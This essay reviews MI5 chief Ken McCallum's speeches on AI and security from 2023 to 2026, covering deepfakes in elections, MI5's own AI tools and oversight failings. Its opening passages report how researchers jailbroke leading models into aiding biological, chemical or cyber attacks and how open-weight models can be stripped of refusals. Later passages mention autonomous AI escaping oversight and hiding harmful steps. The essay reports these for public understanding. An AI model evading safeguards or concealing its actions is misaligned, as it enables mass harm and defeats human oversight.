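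Some of them had become much harder to break, though. The institute had experts try to get help with biological misuse from two leading models released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes with the first, using a jailbreak that was already public, and more than seven hours with the second, for which they had to develop a new one. The institute expected a novice to need far longer.

Biological misuse is one of the areas companies defend most heavily, and the institute often found safeguards elsewhere much easier to get around. Simple, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent models. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute attributed differences in resistance mostly to how much effort companies had put into their defences.

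AI companies' defences against misuse still varied widely in 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compared the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack the researchers tried, and the researchers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. They jailbroke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and costs across the four models differed more than a hundredfold. Attackers can choose the weakest model, so the two strong results offer less protection than they seem to. Even the best defences may not last. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

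Open-weight models are harder to safeguard because their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download. Users can then easily remove its tendency to refuse and switch off any separate monitoring, and the developer cannot fix copies that have already been downloaded. In late 2025 open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so a dangerous ability that a company guards today may be available without safeguards within a year.

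One possible answer is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 the institute reported that this worked well for open-weight models that deal with proteins, but that further training might undo it.

It is harder to say how much a jailbroken model would help a terrorist. The institute found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. This supports McCallum's point about access to dangerous knowledge. But someone with a feasible plan must also get materials, carry out the work and avoid the police. There is still limited evidence that AI has fundamentally changed what terrorists can do.

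### Deepfakes in elections since 2023

There were unusually many elections in 2024, the year after McCallum spoke. The best-known fake came in January, when voters in New Hampshire received calls imitating President Biden's voice. A Democratic political consultant had commissioned the calls and said he wanted to raise the alarm about AI. Michigan Public (2024) reported that he was fined $6 million, and that the feared wave of deceptive deepfakes "didn't really materialize" as the year went on.

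Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes during Britain's general election in July 2024. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reported that such material had not meaningfully affected the results of the British, French or European Parliament elections. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell told MPs more cautiously that the researchers had found no conclusive evidence of a meaningful effect. Stockwell's wording is better because it is very difficult to tell whether a video changed anyone's vote.

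The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* found that half of the uses of AI it examined from 2024 elections around the world were not deceptive. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded that people had overestimated AI's influence on election results, and that older sources of influence had mattered more.

These findings count against the most alarming predictions about 2024, but less against McCallum's, because he had said only that deepfakes had the potential to cause trouble. He had also talked about confusion, which can do damage without changing an election result. The Alan Turing Institute's review of that year's elections found a growing risk to public trust in information, according to Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* (2024).

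Stronger signs that he was right to worry have appeared since then. Days before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. She won easily, but a fake like this could matter in a close contest, and there might be too little time to correct it. The Scottish Election Study's *Fake news, real concern* (2026) described the video and quoted the Rycroft Report, an independent review of foreign interference in British politics, which called Britain's defences "worryingly weak".

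Deepfakes also seem to have become a familiar part of British campaigns. Just before the May 2026 elections, the think tank Demos and the polling company Opinium surveyed 2,005 adults, and 30% said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated content about a candidate or politician (Lepper, 2026, *Almost one in three voters saw ‘deepfake’ AI content of candidates*). An earlier British survey, cited by Calcalist, put exposure to political deepfakes at 5.7%. The two surveys asked different questions, and the later one would also have counted obvious jokes. People are also likely to miss the most convincing fakes and to mistake some real footage for AI, so neither figure reliably measures deception.

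Older kinds of misleading material remained common in the same campaign. Full Fact's *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026) found that parties too often used selective or unreliable data to make exaggerated claims in their leaflets.

AI became a regular campaign tool in the US in 2026. By early October, Franz and Ridout (2026) had found that many of the ads did not disclose their use of AI, as they reported in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the number of AI-generated ads had passed 200 by 24 October and that their effect on the election was still unknown. Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts also feared voters would begin to doubt genuine footage.

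McCallum was therefore right that use of this technology would spread well beyond foreign intelligence services. But the people paying for these advertisements were taking part openly in their own country's politics, and a security service that looks for covert foreign activity can do very little about them.

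## The update of October 2024: AI as MI5's own tool, and what the next two speeches added

McCallum gave an annual update on 8 October 2024 at the Counter Terrorism Operations Centre in west London, where MI5 officers work alongside the police. A year earlier, he had told journalists at Stanford that AI might help terrorists build bombs, but the update contained no such warning. The full text, MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives latest threat update* (2024), mentions AI once, just after the passage on China.

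After urging people who work on advanced technology to follow the Trusted Research and Secure Innovation guidance, McCallum said that MI5 uses Britain's technological edge as well as protecting it. Its officers use AI, "lawfully and ethically", to find threats in "an avalanche of information". He did not say in the speech that AI was making terrorists or hostile states more dangerous.

He does not seem to have said so to reporters afterwards either. The Khaleej Times' *MI5 spy chief details security threats facing UK* (2024) gives his answer about that summer's riots, and Semafor's *MI5 warns UK intelligence agency ‘stretched’ by growing threats* (2024) quotes him on choosing which threats "we just can't get to", but neither reports a remark about AI. The longer accounts in the Alloa Advertiser and in Thompson's *MI5 ‘alive’ to risk Middle East tensions pose to terror threat* (2024) do not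 report one either.

### The internet's part in the threats of 2024

McCallum did blame the internet, at some length. He said lone individuals, indoctrinated online, made up most of the terrorist threat from both Islamists and the extreme right. Some had a weak grasp of the ideology they claimed to follow, and had looked at Islamist and extreme right-wing instructions alongside conspiracy theories. An attacker might have no links to other terrorists and no entry in MI5's records. Officers therefore found it harder to tell terrorism from violence with another cause, such as mental illness, than they had when he worked against al-Qaeda.

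Of the people MI5 was investigating for involvement in terrorism in the UK, 13% were under 18, a threefold increase in three years. That puts the share at about 4% in 2021, when McCallum talked about teenagers without giving a number. According to the Alloa Advertiser, he told reporters that the internet was the "biggest factor" and that "canny online memes" drew children into extreme right-wing views. He did not say how many children the 13% represented, and the share could have risen partly because MI5 was investigating fewer adults.

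In October 2025 he used a different measure, saying that one in five of the previous year's 232 terrorism arrests were of children under 17. The two figures cannot show a trend, because the police arrest only some of the people MI5 investigates and the age limits differ. He also announced an Interventions Centre of Expertise, where staff from the security services and other public services try to help vulnerable young people before a case needs MI5's attention or ends in a prosecution. A year later he disclosed that MI5 had investigated a 13-year-old with extreme right-wing views. According to Anadolu's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief*, what MI5 learned enabled a foreign partner to prevent a lethal attack in its own country.

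McCallum said in the speech that online hatred and disinformation had contributed to the riots of August 2024, which followed the murder of three girls in Southport. But when reporters asked, he attributed the disorder to fairly disorganised and spontaneous activity, not a foreign state, the Khaleej Times reported.

The internet also helped hostile states find people to work for them. European governments had by then expelled more than 750 Russian diplomats, so Russia had turned to private intelligence operatives and criminals, and McCallum called the internet "the crucial platform" connecting them. Iran was using criminals too, from international drug traffickers to petty offenders. In 2025 he added that Russia recruited people on social media, instructed them through encrypted apps and offered to pay them in cryptocurrency. Six Bulgarians convicted that May of spying for Russia were hired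 helpers of this kind, though he did not say how they were recruited.

The number of MI5's state threat investigations had risen by 48% in a year, though part of the rise may reflect MI5's own growing effort, as with the China figure of 2022. Thompson reported that Russia's embassy in London called McCallum's account of Russian activity "unsubstantiated".

The most striking technology in the speech was a 3D-printed armed drone, which had nothing to do with AI. In late 2023 a court had given a man from Coventry a life sentence for designing it for Islamic State in west Africa. The case shows that one person with a printer can help an armed group thousands of miles away. McCallum used it to show that organised groups abroad were again finding support in Britain. In the month before the speech, more than a third of MI5's top-priority investigations had involved a connection to such groups.

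### What MI5 does with AI

McCallum said in 2024 that MI5 was receiving hundreds of fragmentary leads a month, and that deciding which to pursue was harder than at any time he could recall. In his account, people make those decisions and "can't always draw the right deductions from tiny clues", and he did not say that AI ranks the leads.

He was more specific a year later, in the 2025 update (MI5, 2025). He said that officers were running automated searches through collected images to find the one with a gun in it, and were also searching large volumes of suspects' messages for a buried phrase that revealed an assassination plot. Press accounts had differed on whether MI5 was already using the image search when he described it in 2020, but it was in use by 2025.

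Suppose the police seize devices holding 100,000 photographs, ten of which show a gun. A program that searches for guns finds all ten but also wrongly flags 1% of the other photographs. An officer then has about 1,010 pictures to look at instead of 100,000, which may matter a great deal while a suspect is in custody. But officers still have to check the results, because about 99% of the flagged pictures show no gun. McCallum has not published error rates for MI5's tools, so outsiders cannot tell how often they miss something or point to the wrong person.

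Some of MI5's expertise comes from the Alan Turing Institute. ITPro's *MI5 reveals it has been working with an AI non-profit* reported that the partnership McCallum mentioned in his November 2022 speech had existed since 2017. The partnership gives MI5 access to the institute's research as MI5 develops its own AI. UKAuthority's *MI5 and Alan Turing Institute unveil partnership* quoted the institute's director, Adrian Smith, as saying that AI offers new ways to analyse growing volumes of fragmented and complex data.

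In August 2025 the institute agreed to a government demand that it "step up" its defence and national security work. Some of its employees had alleged that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, threatened to withdraw its funding if it did not, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). The institute depends on public money and works with MI5 as a partner, so its involvement is not independent evidence that MI5 uses AI ethically, though the institute can help MI5 build better tools.

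McCallum mentioned two other technologies in 2024. Cloud computing, which provides large shared pools of storage and processing power, gave MI5 faster access to what it needed. Privacy-enhancing techniques let it work with private companies "without either party sharing more than they need to". He did not name a technique or a company.

One technique of this kind is private set intersection, which finds the entries that two lists have in common without either side revealing its list. Suppose MI5 wants to know whether either of two suspects has bought from a chemical supplier. The suspects' phone numbers, shortened for the example, are 2 and 7. The supplier's customers have the numbers 7 and 10. The calculation works like this:

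1. Each side picks a secret number: 3 for MI5 and 5 for the supplier.
2. MI5 raises its entries to the power of 3, divides by 23 and keeps the remainders, 8 and 21. It sends these to the supplier.
3. The supplier raises them to the power of 5, again keeps the remainders after dividing by 23, and sends back 16 and 14.
4. The supplier does the same with its own entries, 7 and 10, and sends MI5 the results, 17 and 19.
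5. MI5 raises those to the power of 3, keeps the remainders, and gets 14 and 5.

Every entry has now gone through both secret numbers. The order makes no difference, so a phone number on both lists gives the same result. Here the match is 14, so MI5 learns that its second suspect is a customer. It does not learn the other customer's number, and the supplier does not learn whom MI5 asked about. Anyone could undo numbers this small by trial and error, so real systems use much larger ones.

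The method protects the supplier's other customers well. But because the supplier cannot see MI5's question, it cannot object if MI5 has no good reason to ask it, so someone else has to check MI5's reason.

### "Lawfully": the oversight system and the ruling of January 2023

That check is supposed to come from the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 and the bodies that enforce it. The Act allows MI5 to hold information in bulk, mostly about people of no interest to the service. A bulk personal dataset might be a list of travellers or passport holders. Bulk communications data records who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. MI5 has to follow safeguards on how long it keeps this material and when it reviews and deletes it.

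MI5 broke these rules for years. Liberty and Privacy International took the agency to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal in January 2020, and three judges ruled on the case, *Liberty -v- Security Service* (2023), on 30 January 2023. It concerned bulk data in parts of MI5's computer systems that the open judgment identifies only by code names. MI5 had already conceded that it did not comply with the safeguards between 2016 and 2019, according to a summary by the barristers Milford and Bethell (2023).

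The Investigatory Powers Tribunal found "very serious failings" at the highest levels of MI5 from as early as 2014, according to Privacy International's *Landmark ruling exposes years of rule breaking by MI5* (2023), which also said that successive Home Secretaries had ignored signs of unlawful behaviour. Liberty's *Landmark Snoopers’ Charter ruling exposes years of rule-breaking by MI5* (2023) added that MI5 had breached its duty of candour, the obligation to tell a court what it needs to know even when the facts are unhelpful. Both groups were parties to the case and had reason to describe their victory in strong terms, but the tribunal itself confirmed the candour finding in a later decision on whether to reopen an earlier case, decided in judgments of 2016 and 2018.

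The ruling was about how MI5 stored and deleted data, and the admitted failings ended in 2019, the year before McCallum took charge, so none of this shows that MI5 was using AI unlawfully in October 2024. It does show that MI5 can break the law for years before the public finds out. Ministers and judges approve MI5's warrants largely based on what it tells them, and in this case it had not been candid even with the tribunal.

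AI also makes the rules on deletion more important. Wrongly keeping a dataset that nobody has time to read is a real but limited intrusion, but once software can search all of it in seconds, MI5 can scrutinise anyone in it at any time.

McCallum returned to the subject of the courts in October 2025, after what he called a year of "difficulties". He said that a secret agency has an additional duty to meet the highest standards in what it submits to courts, and accepted that their criticism of MI5 was fair. This is a better answer than "lawfully and ethically", because he admits that MI5's assurances need checking.

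### October 2025: AI becomes a threat

McCallum first included AI among the threats in an annual update on 16 October 2025, at Thames House. He said that would-be terrorists "already try to harness AI" for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance of targets, and that states used it to manipulate elections and improve their cyber-attacks. His wording about terrorists leaves open how far they had succeeded, but news reports made the claim firmer. Insurance Journal, for example, said that terrorists employed AI for propaganda and reconnaissance.

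He then said MI5 also had to consider "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems" that might escape human oversight and control, a danger he had not mentioned in his speeches between 2021 and 2024. An autonomous system carries out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. If it took a harmful step and concealed it, there might be no spy or terrorist behind the harm for MI5 to find.

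McCallum was visibly worried about sounding foolish. He said he would choose his words carefully because of the risk of "hype and scare-mongering", that he was not forecasting a Hollywood film, and that he was on the whole optimistic about technology. AI might never "mean" harm, he said, but it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause it. He gave no example and no estimate of how likely such harm was. He claimed only that MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute should be thinking about the problem now, which even someone who considers the danger remote could easily defend.

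### October 2026: bioweapons and the AI Threat Assessment Centre

He was less hesitant on 13 October 2026. He said AI was "supercharging" the contest between cyber attackers and defenders, and could produce propaganda tailored to each person. He also said MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. This went further than his 2025 remark because it described people MI5 had caught, but he still did not say whether AI had made them more capable. Drones that use AI, he said, added "a new twist".

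His greatest concern about misuse was biological. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reported that he feared terrorists might develop bioweapons or even create new pathogens. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* that this had not happened. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, whom Constantin quotes from the Guardian, thought states and well-resourced groups were the more immediate concern. In her view, AI amplifies people's existing expertise but does not remove the need for it.

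Lentzos's argument makes an attack by an untrained individual with a chatbot seem unlikely for now, but it is less reassuring about a group that has recruited a trained biologist. McCallum could reasonably call bioweapons the gravest misuse because of how many people they might kill, even if other misuses are much more likely.

He also called AI a risk in itself, an idea he had introduced a year earlier with several disclaimers. He said people had no experience of facing "an actor which is smarter than we are". On the same day, OpenAI told a committee of MPs that more incidents of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes might come to light.

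McCallum's practical response was the AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC). It sits inside MI5 and draws on experts from the AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the National Crime Agency. MI5 already had similar centres for terrorism and state threats. McCallum said AITAC would "separate the bluster from the realities". When asked how it would work, he said it would give the government "a single version of the truth". Without it, different departments might offer ministers competing views.

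The mix of staff makes sense because people who test AI models know what the models can do but may know little about what terrorists are trying to do, while MI5 understands terrorists' aims but may know little about the models. But a single agreed assessment means that if the centre is wrong, every department that relies on it will be wrong in the same way. On a subject this uncertain, ministers may sometimes need to hear the disagreement.

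According to Constantin, McCallum also said in the speech that MI5's caseload of state threats had quadrupled over the past decade. Khanna (2026), in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, reported this as a fourfold increase in threats from hostile states, but the figure measures MI5's workload. McCallum did not attribute the increase to AI.

Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism, reviewed the speech in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats*. She thought AITAC made sense, citing News Harvest, a programme in which supporters of Islamic State used an AI-generated newsreader. But she argued that McCallum understated the role of algorithms, the systems that choose what each social media user sees next. He mentioned "polarizing algorithms" and what they feed to teenagers only in passing. She also criticised him for leaving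 out the word "hate", at a time when recorded hate crime in England and Wales had risen by 7% in a year.

Her point about algorithms applies even more to the 2024 update. McCallum blamed the internet for radicalising children and said extremists had a shrewd understanding of online culture, but he did not mention recommendation systems. Many of these systems use machine learning, so a form of AI may have been helping to spread extremist material well before he began to describe AI as a threat. It is harder to establish how much difference they make, because a teenager who watches a lot of extremist videos may have gone looking for them. MI5 also has no power to change what a platform recommends, which may be one reason McCallum left the subject out.
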